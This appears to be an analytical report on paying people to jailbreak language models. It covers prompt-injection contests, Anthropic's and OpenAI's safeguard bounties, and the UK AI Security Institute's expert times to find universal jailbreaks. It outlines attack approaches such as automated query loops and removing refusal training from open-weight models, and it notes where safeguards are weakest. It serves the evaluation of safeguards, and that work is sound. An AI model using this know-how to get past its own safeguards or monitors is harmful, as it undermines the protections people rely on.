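Five people tied at 924, which was probably the maximum that counted, since a tie among so many below the maximum would be a remarkable coincidence. That number equals 21 models times 44 goals, so the rules may have left out one model's worth of combinations. Each of the five succeeded on at least 95% of all 968 combinations. The human contest run by Nasr and colleagues left open whether a crowd's perfect score reflects strong individuals or many tries by different people. Here, single attackers with a month to work came close to a perfect score alone.

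The top ten contestants won about $53,700, or 31% of the prize money. Gray Swan paid prizes to 161 people, so more than nine in ten contestants earned nothing. The highest earner finished fourth and won two and a half times as much as the fifth-place contestant, who had the same number of scored successes. At $50 an hour, the fourth-place winnings would cover 185 hours of work and the fifth-place winnings 73. Gray Swan published counts of attempts but not hours, so readers can't tell whether the prizes covered the contestants' time. The top ten also received fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the AI Security Institute, which may have been worth more to some of them than the cash.

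### What the prizes rewarded

Gray Swan offered $45,000 in *Agent Red Teaming* to the 100 people with the most successes overall. It split another $45,000 into three equal pools and divided each pool evenly among the successes in one part of the contest. Only the first 15,000 successes counted towards a pool, so each counted success was worth at least $1. A further $25,800 paid for $300 bounties on first successes.

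Because the pools paid the same for every success, contestants did best by starting with the weakest models. But no one could score twice on the same combination, so anyone trying to top the leaderboard eventually had to attack the strongest models too. The number of attempts fits this explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet received 56% more attempts than Llama 3.3 70B, even though attacks succeeded once every 62 attempts on Claude and once every 15 on Llama. The $300 bounties and speed-based tiebreaks favoured people who already had working attacks. Someone who needed three weeks to develop a new technique would have missed most of the bounty money.

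In Microsoft's $10,000 contest, described in *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge* (2025), teams earned bonus points for solving levels that few other teams solved and for being among the first to solve a level. The first bonus gave more weight to difficulty and partly made up for the extra time that hard levels take. It is an imperfect signal because a team can't know in advance how many others will solve a level.

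In their human contest, Nasr and colleagues offered $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge and subtracted a prompt's length from its score. A contestant who had already beaten a defence therefore had good reason to keep submitting shorter versions. These extra attempts counted towards the success rate, although they tested how short an attack could be, not whether the defence worked. The prizes for overall score fell steeply, from $8,000 for first place to $3,500 for second and $250 for seventh, so most contestants could expect little beyond the $200 awards.

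A small contest in Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* offered four $250 prizes for the attacks that judges found most interesting, regardless of speed. That rule encourages variety but gives contestants no reason to test how reliably their attacks work.

### Paying for evidence at DEF CON

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a challenge at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, in which 495 people spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The organisers paid participants for statistical evidence that the model did not behave as its documentation stated. For example, if the documentation stated that the model refused 95% of some type of toxic question, one harmful answer was not enough, and a participant needed enough answers to show that the true refusal rate was lower.

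Most participants were used to looking for single exploits, and many submitted one jailbreak at a time. During the first day, the organisers introduced a $50 reward for an interesting single example and a $500 reward for evidence of a systematic failure. A systematic report therefore pays more per hour only if it takes less than ten times as long as a single example. Participants soon began mass-producing jailbreaks for $50 each. At the end of that day, the organisers stopped paying for single jailbreaks and accepted only systematic evidence of them.

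Participants responded to the change within hours. One security engineer who had been submitting single jailbreaks switched to systematic tests and finished with $2,350, including a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues believe that he would have given up without the early $50 payments, and that he also needed the stricter rule to produce better evidence. In an account published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the winner of the prize for best single submission recalls stopping at eight successful prompts because the model was slow. After a judge explained that 20 would be enough for the higher reward, the winner wrote 12 more.

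This is the closest any of these contests came to changing the reward while keeping the model and the people the same. It still doesn't isolate the effect of pay, because the judges were also coaching participants and everyone had a day's practice by the time the final rule took effect. The organisers received 200 reports and paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 available. While reviewing the reports, they discovered that they had connected OLMo's safety filter more permissively than they intended, so the contest had tested a system that was easier to jailbreak than the one they meant to test.

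### Comparing models in the same contest

Participants in a contest do not treat every model equally, so attack success rates may not be comparable across models, even though every model faces the same participants under the same rules.

OpenAI's o3 entered the Agent Red Teaming Challenge late and received only 13,958 attempts, while most models received between 60,000 and 120,000. By then, contestants had practised for weeks and collected attacks that worked on other models. Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated o3's 2.50% attack success rate, which was still the sixth lowest. GPT-5.1 likewise joined the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena only in the final wave.

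Contestants could also choose their targets and switch at any time. To reduce the effect of reputation, Dziemian and colleagues gave every model a random pseudonym for each participant and listed the models alphabetically by pseudonym. The interface selected the first one by default, so each person started with an effectively random model. But after some practice, a contestant can tell which models are easier to attack. Most models attracted between 130 and 160 attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's number of attackers and the attack success rate. They take this as a sign that differences in success rate reflect the models. This is only moderately reassuring because 50 people made most of the attempts, and they may have given very different amounts of attention to two models with 150 attackers each.

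The contest run by Nasr and colleagues shows that comparing success rates between challenges can be badly misleading. They offered the same task with and without the PromptGuard filter. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, contestants succeeded in 9.3% of submissions without the filter and 23.8% with it. The rate was also higher with the filter for four of the other five models. A filter that only blocks text can hardly help an attacker, so the two challenges probably drew different people, or the same people at different stages of practice. Nasr and colleagues also note that most submissions may come from inexperienced contestants or from people submitting the same thing repeatedly. The success rate per submission can therefore fall because more beginners joined.

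Replaying the same attacks against every model removes these differences in effort. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks, Claude Opus 4.5 was still the strongest, with 2.5% succeeding against it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by far the weakest in the contest, did slightly better in the replay than two other models. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini, compared with 53% against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B and 51% against Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. The two methods therefore rank model families in broadly the same order but differ on exact ranks.

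Replaying attacks also introduces a bias, because the results depend on which models the attacks first beat. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, while attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked 0% of the time on Opus and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Contestants had found far more attacks against weak models, so the collection contained 344 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 from Opus. A strong model would look worse if more of the attacks came from strong models. Contestants had also adapted successful attacks from one model to the next during the contest, which makes attacks look more transferable than if people had developed them separately. Dziemian and colleagues replayed each attack only once per model, and attacks often failed even on the model they had originally beaten.

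### Contestants and real attackers

Contestants in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena saw the whole conversation up to the point where they could insert text, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. A criminal who plants instructions on a web page usually knows neither. The organisers also asked providers to switch off any separate filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single-turn attack.

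That description is right about the attacker's knowledge but overstates the effort. Under Gray Swan's general rules in mid-2025, contestants could not use scripts or bots to write or submit attacks, and could not share jailbreaks until the company had awarded all the prizes. Real attackers can do both, and a group that pooled its discoveries and automated repeated attempts could exceed the contest's success rates, even with less information about each target.

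### What contests have not tested

None of the contests described here assigned prize money or time at random, so none can show how much either one changes the result. The $171,800 challenge and the $40,000 arena had similar overall success rates per attempt (3.5% and 3.2%), but this doesn't show that money makes no difference, because the later contest also had newer models, different goals and a requirement to conceal the attack.

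A contest could test the effect of prize size directly. Organisers might randomly offer half the entrants $50 for a first success on a goal and the other half $500, give everyone the same targets, and log their hours. The difference in goals achieved would measure how pay affects people who had already entered. To learn whether larger prizes attract better attackers, organisers would have to advertise different amounts to different groups before sign-up.

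Prizes have continued to grow. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform on 20 October 2026 with a $300,000 competition called Indirect Prompt Injection Black. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI provided the prize money, and Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until 2 November.

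Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in the company's first contest, in September 2024, people often broke the weakest models within minutes and could usually break the strongest within about a day. Models have since become harder to break, and attacking agents takes more technical skill. Fredrikson said fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The platform's community has about 15,000 members, but he believes the number would be falling if the company had not worked to keep members engaged. The new platform offers beginners' challenges and training certificates to bring in more people.

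A shrinking pool of experts would make future contests harder to interpret. If success rates fall in 2026, the cause could be stronger models or the absence of a few dozen people who used to do most of the attacking. The larger prizes may bring some of them back, and success rates could then rise even if the models have improved.

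## Bug bounties and paid testing of AI safeguards

Prize contests pay for successes across many goals, so they nearly always produce some. AI developers' bounties on their safeguards pay mainly for a universal jailbreak, which is rare enough that often nobody finds one. Anthropic has published the most detail about such tests. Its tests target Constitutional Classifiers, which screen both requests and Claude's answers for material that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

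### Anthropic's first bounty

In August 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $15,000 for each new universal jailbreak of an unreleased safeguard. About 800 people applied. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that Claude 3 Opus scored the applications for effort, skill and ethics, and that Anthropic invited 405 people, nearly all of them high scorers. Of these, 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

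Participants had two months to find one technique that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions. As in Anthropic's later tests, an answer passed if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards, and the reward grew with the number of passing answers. Anthropic told participants how the system was built and let them revise each report once, after they learned which answers had passed.

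None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When Anthropic required as much detail as a model without safeguards would give, no report passed on more than five. Participants had also learned to satisfy the automated grader with long answers to harmless-sounding versions of the questions, and many of the passing answers contained the right terms but no usable instructions. Because a lenient grader makes passing easier, this strengthens the finding that no report passed on all ten. But participants could earn full payment with half the detail a model without safeguards would give, and the researchers acknowledge that participants might have found more powerful attacks with enough incentive.

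One report seemed to succeed at first because a software fault had let answers continue for up to 128 tokens (word fragments) after the classifier flagged them. Anthropic did not count this as a failure of the classifier, though an attacker would have no reason to care about the distinction.

The usual figure of 3,000 hours for this test is a cautious estimate. The researchers divided time into fixed intervals and counted each one in which a participant sent a query. They chose the interval length to match the hours 69 participants reported in a survey. Their central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that participants may have overstated their hours.

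### What zero finds can show

Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and that every tester is equally good. The chance of finding none in T hours is then e^(−λT). The highest rate that would still produce a null result 5% of the time satisfies e^(−λT) = 0.05, which gives

λ = ln(20) / T ≈ 3 / T

The 95% upper bound on the rate is one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours for 3,000 hours of testing, and about one per 1,600 hours for 4,720 hours. The true rate could be far lower, or zero. But a rate of one per 1,000 hours would not protect a system for long, because twenty attackers working 100 hours each would have an 86% chance of finding at least one universal jailbreak.

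The bound is weaker when testers differ in skill. The 3,000 hours were spread over 183 people, or about 16 hours each. Suppose only five of them could find a universal jailbreak, each at a rate of one per 100 hours. If those five worked the average time, they contributed 82 hours in total, and there is a 44% chance that none of them would find one. The group's average rate would be one per 3,660 hours, which is well within the bound, yet any one of the five would have an 86% chance of finding a jailbreak in 200 hours.

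Learning has a similar effect. If everyone needs 30 hours of groundwork before having a real chance of finding anything, people who work 16 hours each will find nothing, no matter how many there are. A total of 3,000 hours could mean 183 people who each worked about 16 hours or 30 people who each worked 100, and the formula gives the same result for both.

People who quit after ten hours never reach the more productive hours that follow, and the most skilled may leave first because their time is worth more elsewhere. Early quitting would do no harm if the rate really were constant over time and equal across people, since every hour of work would then be worth the same.

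### The public demo of February 2025

On 3 February 2025, Anthropic opened a week-long demo in which anyone could attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by a newer version of the classifiers. The demo had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that 339 people had more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants or teams did in the last two.

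Only one of the four winners, a team of two people, had what Anthropic accepted as a universal jailbreak. Anthropic called another winner's jailbreak borderline because it relied on supplying parts of one answer and needed substantial changes for some other questions. The remaining two winners passed with several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. The four shared $55,000.

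The figure of 339 includes only people who passed at least one question. In total, 13,960 people tried the demo and spent more than 10,000 hours on it. The filter reasonably excludes casual visitors, but it also excludes anyone who tried hard and failed at the first question. Testers therefore found one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours if only the 339 people's time is counted, or one in more than 10,000 hours if everyone's is.

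Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that each demo winner needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Working 50 hours in a week is roughly a full-time job or more. In the first bounty, the average active participant worked about 16 hours, or 26 on the central estimate, and both figures are lower than what any demo winner needed. The comparison shows that a large total of hours can be misleading, but it doesn't prove that the first search was too shallow, because some participants surely worked much longer than the average.

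### Comparing the two tests

Much more than the incentives changed after the first bounty, so the headline results alone do not show that prize money was the reason testers found a jailbreak the first bounty had missed.

| | First bounty | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| System | Prototype classifiers covering four types of weapon | Newer classifiers covering chemical weapons |
| Refusals | About 44% of ordinary traffic | Probably far fewer |
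| Questions | Ten | Eight |
| Scoring | Half the detail of an unguarded model, with one resubmission | Automated grader that participants could use repeatedly |
| Crowd | 405 invited, 183 active | Open to all, 339 past the first question |
| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Reward | Up to $15,000 per report, with partial payments | None at first, then $10,000 and $20,000 for the first to succeed |

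The refusal rate alone could explain the different results. A classifier that blocks 44% of ordinary requests leaves an attacker few prompts that could work, but it would be too restrictive to sell. In Anthropic's own tests, its updated classifiers raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, though the demo may have used a stricter setting.

Feedback may have mattered nearly as much. Demo participants needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader to pass the sixth question. Participants in the first bounty got one round per report. Real attackers would get no feedback unless they tried the instructions, so the demo was easier than a real attack in this respect.

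The demo's incentives were not clearly stronger than the first bounty's. The demo had a higher top prize, but Anthropic announced it two days after the demo began and offered it only to the first person to qualify. The first bounty paid for every qualifying report, including partial successes. The other $25,000 that demo winners received can't have motivated them, because Anthropic decided to pay it afterwards.

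Chance could also explain the difference. If the two systems were equally hard to break and attackers found one universal jailbreak in 6,700 hours of combined work, it would fall within the demo's 3,700 hours 55% of the time. Finding one in one test and none in the other is therefore almost no evidence that the discovery rates differed, and comparing the tests reveals almost nothing about the effect of pay.

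### What testers earned and why they took part

Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total for the first bounty, including almost $3,000 for answering the survey. That is about $32 an hour over 3,000 hours, or $20 over 4,720. Without partial rewards, a single full award of $15,000 would have paid the group $5 an hour over 3,000 hours. The demo's $55,000 comes to about $15 an hour over the reported 3,700 hours, or less than $6 if all participants' time is included.

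These averages are low for skilled technical work, which suggests that many participants had other reasons to take part, but money may still have mattered. The team that won $20,000 would have earned $400 per hour of work if it took the winners' average of 50 hours, and a confident expert might reasonably have expected to do much better than the average participant. A prize can also attract people who like a small chance of a large sum.

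Interviews give more direct evidence about motives. For *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people who attacked language models. The interviewees named curiosity, fun and concern about the technology as motives, along with professional and social ones. Researchers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) often became interested in red teaming after seeing users get past safeguards and share the conversations online. Others wanted to fill technical gaps or were responding to their organisations' priorities.

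People with these motives will work for less than their time is worth, but they choose what to work on. Their curiosity may fade once a problem becomes repetitive, while a patient attacker would continue. The interviews provide little evidence about criminals, because Inie and colleagues define red teaming as non-malicious.

Free access to a model can also reward participants. In later bounties, Anthropic gave participants credits to use its models, and some apparently used them for purposes other than testing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* therefore counts attempts only from accounts with more than 5% of their queries blocked. Anthropic eventually replaced the credits with access to one test model.

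Other testers are paid whether or not they find anything. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic had crowd workers attack models by hand. Developers have since used attacks collected this way to train models to refuse, although *Constitutional Classifiers* notes that such training still leaves models open to universal jailbreaks. Contracted experts contribute knowledge that most jailbreakers lack. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience questioning Claude Opus 4 for three days, with and without its safety training. They were assessing how much the model could help with a weapon, so a fixed period made sense. Three days would be a short search for a universal jailbreak, since the fastest demo winner needed 33 hours.

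### The later bounties

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The programme closed within weeks, and its participants moved to an ongoing, invitation-only programme that began with Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic listed rewards from $1,500 to $26,000 that month, and calculated that a skilled tester who needed 50 hours to earn the top reward would make $520 an hour. A tester with only a one in ten chance of succeeding after 50 hours would average $52 an hour, and would earn nothing nine times out of ten.

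A continuing bounty also alerts a developer to new jailbreaks. Anthropic can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days of learning about a jailbreak, so it mainly needs to hear about each one before attackers have used it for long. Early reports depend on finders preferring the bounty to other offers. Anthropic planned to watch for black-market sales and to consider raising its rewards if jailbreaks were worth more than it was paying. It had also planned to search past conversations for jailbreaks, but by February 2026 it had made this a lower priority because the results were not useful enough, so voluntary reports matter more.

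*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four versions of the safeguard, using bounties with top rewards between $25,000 and $35,000. A high-risk flaw is an attack that gets passing answers to more than five of eight questions. The last column counts attacks that got passing answers to all eight.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
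| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| A cheap classifier backed by a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Testers found one high-risk flaw per 198,000 attempts in the final version, compared with one per 53,000 in the first. If the final version had been no better, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 flaws on average, but one or none about 12% of the time, so the improvement is likely but not certain. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, which puts the upper bound on the rate of universal jailbreaks at about one per 580 hours. This bound is weaker than the first bounty's because the test was shorter.

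For its tests of the last two versions, Anthropic also raised the maximum reward to $35,000, paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrower attacks, and added bonuses for especially detailed answers. It gave participants practice questions with their marking schemes and replaced four of the eight target questions. Paying less for narrower attacks gives people less reason to report one that works on six of the eight questions, so the count of high-risk flaws could fall even if the system were no stronger.

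The most informative result comes from the third version, in which bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts, but expert red teamers outside the bounty found several. According to the paper, the experts needed substantial effort and automated tools. Both groups attacked the same system, so the bounty's null result reflected the limits of the participants' search. The paper doesn't report the experts' hours or pay, so it's unclear whether they succeeded because of skill, persistence or better tools.

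### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run a series of similar bounties for jailbreaks that extract dangerous biological information. The first, *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. It offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all ten questions in a new chat, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered using several prompts. *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept those rewards and added a requirement that the prompt not trigger moderation. In April 2026, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions to five and kept the $25,000 reward. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme continuous and doubled the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

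For a tester whose time is worth $50 an hour, this increase raises the most time worth spending per find from 500 hours to 1,000. But requiring a single prompt weakens the incentive to search. A real attacker can reword a technique for each question, but that approach earned at most $10,000 in OpenAI's first two bounties. The 2025 terms also paid only the first person to succeed, so participants who thought a rival was ahead had reason to stop.

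OpenAI requires participants to keep all prompts, answers, findings and communications confidential. When it doubled the reward, it did not say how many people had taken part in earlier rounds, how long they had worked or whether anyone had won. The increase could mean that nobody had found a universal jailbreak and OpenAI wanted a deeper search, that too few good testers had applied, or that jailbreaks had become more valuable. Without results, the bounties provide no evidence of how robust the models are.

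### The developer as buyer

A developer that pays for testing wants to learn about flaws before criminals do. It also wants to release its product, and a test that finds nothing helps justify the release. The developer chooses the reward, the scope, who gets access and what the public learns, so it can make a null result more likely without being dishonest.

The choice of questions can have a large effect on measured robustness. In Anthropic's first bounty, the hardest question had passing answers in four reports and the easiest in more than 30. A developer that picked only hard questions would get a higher measure of robustness for the same safeguard. The researchers recommend choosing questions that a malicious person would need answered. This is a good rule, but outsiders can't check whether a developer followed it when the questions are secret.

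*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that these programmes are too narrow. Google does not pay for jailbreaks that only produce forbidden content. OpenAI's general safety bounty, separate from its biology bounty, also excludes them and requires a flaw to be reproducible at least half the time. An attack that works 40% of the time would not qualify, though five independent attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one success.

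The essay reports that OpenAI's general safety bounty had rewarded only six flaws since July 2025, with a recent average payment of $250. The small number of rewards is weak evidence that flaws are rare, because $250 pays for only five hours of work at $50 an hour. The essay's writer nevertheless thinks that robust systems are the most likely explanation.

Restricting access has benefits. Anthropic says that invitations let it respond to submissions quickly, and vetting seems sensible when the subject is biological weapons. But capable people without a track record may never get in.

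The developer usually judges the results as well. In 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, alongside a HackerOne programme for reporting them. The scale combines four scores, for how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Anthropic may raise the calculated severity but not lower it. This limits the temptation to play down a serious report, although Anthropic's staff still decide the four scores.

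Anthropic has been more open than its incentives alone would suggest. Within days of the demo's end, it announced that a participant had found a universal jailbreak, and it also paid two winners who did not qualify for the original prizes. Its disclosures are uneven, though. The universal jailbreaks that experts found outside the bounty appear in a footnote to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, and Anthropic's public summary of the paper omits them. A developer can reasonably keep the prompts secret, but it could report the number of testers, their hours and their successes without helping an attacker.

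## Expert time needed to find a jailbreak

An employer of a small expert team can record how long its members work, whereas the organisers of a bounty have to estimate participants' hours. The UK's AI Security Institute has published expert times for several systems. Hours are easy to picture, and a longer time to jailbreak suggests a stronger safeguard. But even Xander Davies, the head of the institute's red team, calls time a "pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025).

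### What the clock measures

Expert time could be measured from when an expert first opens the system, but much of the useful work may have been done earlier. Davies's team had spent two years attacking models from most of the leading developers, and experts carry techniques and software from one system to the next. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the team, after meeting a refusal, used a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated questions until the model complied. If such a program took 200 hours to write and one hour to run, the jailbreak took one hour or 201, depending on whether the writing time is counted. The lower figure predicts how quickly the same team could break the next system, and the higher one is closer to what a newcomer would need.

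Working time also differs from elapsed time. Five experts who work together for two hours have spent ten expert hours. A program that runs overnight may take ten hours but need only ten minutes of anyone's attention.

The institute measures how long experts take to find a universal jailbreak that reliably extracts forbidden information, with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. These times should be longer than those for the isolated jailbreaks that people post online, because a single harmful answer does not meet this standard.

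### From ten minutes to seven hours

By December 2025, Davies's team had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The time this took varied widely. The largest gap was between two unnamed models released six months apart, both tested on requests about biological misuse. An expert jailbroke the first in 10 minutes by finding and applying a publicly known weakness. The second took over seven hours and required a new, more complex attack.

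The institute calls this a 40-fold increase. Seven hours is 420 minutes, so the ratio is at least 42. The first attack succeeded on 98% of requests and the second on 89%, so reaching 98% on the second model might have taken even longer.

The ratio is much less precise than it looks, because it compares one test of each model. If the chance of finding a jailbreak is constant from hour to hour, search times vary so much by luck that a 42-fold gap between two searches is consistent, at 90% confidence, with average times that differ by anything from about 2-fold to 800-fold. The second model was very probably harder for this team to break, but two searches are too few to show how much harder.

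The two times also measure different kinds of work. The 10 minutes were spent looking up and applying an attack that someone else had invented. If nobody had published that attack, jailbreaking the first model might have taken hours too.

Part of the gap could also come from differences between developers rather than six months of progress. The institute found a tenfold gap between two recent models from different developers, and similar or larger gaps in other comparisons.

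| What differs | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | At least 42 |
| Developer | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| Type of request, same model | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological) | 30 |
| Access to the model's weights | 20 minutes (open) | 5 hours (closed) | 15 |

The institute's chart marks each of the last three gaps "+10x", which undersells the differences by type of request and by access.

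The gap between types of request arises because developers often build extra monitoring for one category of misuse and protect the others less. Davies thinks this explains why a new model can look very robust in its developer's documents while people on social media quickly post harmful answers from it. Protection can also be uneven within a category. The testers found that some malicious requests got an answer without any jailbreak.

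Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its users can cheaply remove the training that makes it refuse and switch off any separate monitor. The developer can't repair copies people already have, so 20 minutes of work on an open model gives lasting access, while five hours on a closed model gives access only until the developer finds and blocks the technique.

### Capability and robustness

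The institute found little evidence that more capable models are more robust, although they might be expected to recognise a disguised harmful request and so take longer to break. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a difficult science exam, with how well they resisted attacks collected in its Agent Security Challenge, a public competition it held with Gray Swan. Differences in exam scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness between models (R² = 0.097, equivalent to a correlation of 0.31). With about 20 models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

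The comparison measured how often attacks on agents succeeded, not how many hours they took, so it is only indirect evidence about time to jailbreak. Davies still draws the same conclusion from his team's work, and attributes the longer times mainly to companies' investment in classifiers and additional training. The AI Security Institute adds that a more capable model may even be easier to attack if its monitor is a weaker model that can't follow everything the user and the main model write to each other.

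### Newer figures from 2026

The public 2026 results concern cyberattacks instead of biology. In the spring, the institute's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-turn requests to a model acting as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies to a different system from the one OpenAI later offered.

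Six hours is close to the times for biological misuse in 2025 and far above the 10 minutes for a request outside biology. Developers may have extended their strongest safeguards to cyberattacks, but the evidence is thin. The institute describes the 10-minute request only as non-biological, so it could have concerned a subject that developers still protect lightly.

The institute later tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds before its general release in July 2026. It found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The testers had much more information than an ordinary attacker. They could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each message. OpenAI worked to block the reported jailbreaks, but the institute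 expected more testing to find similar ones.

Safeguards may have kept improving even though the times in 2025 and 2026 are similar, because attackers have improved as well. Davies says his team has responded to each advance in defence with more sophisticated attacks. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A safeguard that lasts six hours against 2026 tools might have lasted far longer against 2025 tools. The institute could separate the two effects by running its current tools against an old system unchanged since its first test.

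### Searches that end without a jailbreak

If a tester stops after 20 hours without finding a jailbreak, their time to jailbreak is more than 20 hours. Statisticians call such an observation censored. The usual mistakes are to leave it out of the average or to treat it as a success at 20 hours.

Suppose five equally experienced testers attack two systems, with a limit of 20 hours on each.

| Tester | System X | System Y |
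|---|---|---|
| A | Success at 4 hours | Success at 6 hours |
| B | Success at 8 hours | Stopped at 20 hours |
| C | Success at 12 hours | Stopped at 20 hours |
| D | Stopped at 20 hours | Stopped at 20 hours |
| E | Stopped at 20 hours | Stopped at 20 hours |
| Average of successes only | 8 hours | 6 hours |
| Total hours divided by successes | 21 hours | 86 hours |

If the organiser drops the unfinished searches, System Y seems easier to break than System X, although four of the five testers failed to break System Y. This happens because the average then excludes the longest searches, and stronger systems have more of them. Counting each unfinished search as a success at 20 hours gives averages of 12.8 hours for System X and 17.2 for System Y, which puts the systems in the right order but still underestimates both times.

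The last row assumes that testers find jailbreaks at a constant rate. The best estimate of that rate is the number of successes divided by all the hours worked, including the hours of people who found nothing. For System X this is 3 successes in 64 hours, or one per 21 hours. This 21-hour average is longer than any tester worked, so it relies on the rate staying the same after the 20-hour limit. If testers D and E had run out of ideas, the true average could be much longer.

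The median does not depend on this assumption. Three of the five testers broke System X within 12 hours, so the median is 12 hours however long the other two would have taken. For System Y, the median is known only to be more than 20 hours.

Testers do not always stop at the same time. If tester E had left System X after 10 hours to do other work, those 10 hours would still be useful evidence. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, looks at each success in turn and asks what share of the people still searching had not yet succeeded. If n people are searching when d of them succeed, the share of searches still without a jailbreak is multiplied by 1 − d/n. For System X this gives

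4/5 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 30%

after 12 hours, because only testers C and D were still searching when C succeeded. The method assumes that people who leave early would have done about as well as those who stay. That is reasonable for someone called away to another project. A tester who leaves because they are stuck would probably have taken longer than average, and the estimate would then make the system look weaker than it is.

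An organiser also has to decide whose time matters. Criminals can share a jailbreak, so the fastest tester's time may be the most relevant. For System X that was 4 hours, by which point the five testers had spent 20 expert hours between them. Someone who hired only one of them at random should expect to wait much longer than 4 hours.

### The cost of an expert's time

At an illustrative wage of $100 an hour, the first of the institute's two models cost about $17 to break and the second cost at least $700. A higher wage would raise both amounts but leave the ratio the same. The amounts matter as well as the ratio, because $700 would deter few organised groups even though it is a 40-fold increase.

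That $700 covers labour but not computing, the team's existing tools and experience, or the difficulty of finding an expert willing to help with a biological weapon. OpenAI's bounty offers $50,000 for a universal biology jailbreak of its recent models, about 70 times as much. Either people with the institute's skills are scarce, or those models are much harder to break without the institute's access.

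A dollar figure can also describe a search that has not yet found a jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models and found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in the GPT-5.6 family, for less than an estimated $14,000. That figure is a lower bound, equivalent to 140 hours of work at $100 an hour. The institute had often needed only hours to break GPT-5.6. The results need not conflict, since the institute could see inside the safeguards and OpenAI had worked to block the jailbreaks the institute reported. But someone who read only one of these results would judge the model's robustness very differently from someone who read only the other.

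### Novices and people who reuse a jailbreak

The institute expects a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop an attack like the one on its second model, though this is a judgement, not a measurement. If a novice made progress at a fiftieth of the expert's rate, the search would take 350 hours, or about nine weeks of full-time work. Many novices would give up or lose their accounts before then.

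A novice would also find it harder to know when to stop. The institute warns that its success rates measure how often a model complied, not whether the answers were accurate or usable by a novice. A novice might act on a wrong answer that an expert in biology could discard.

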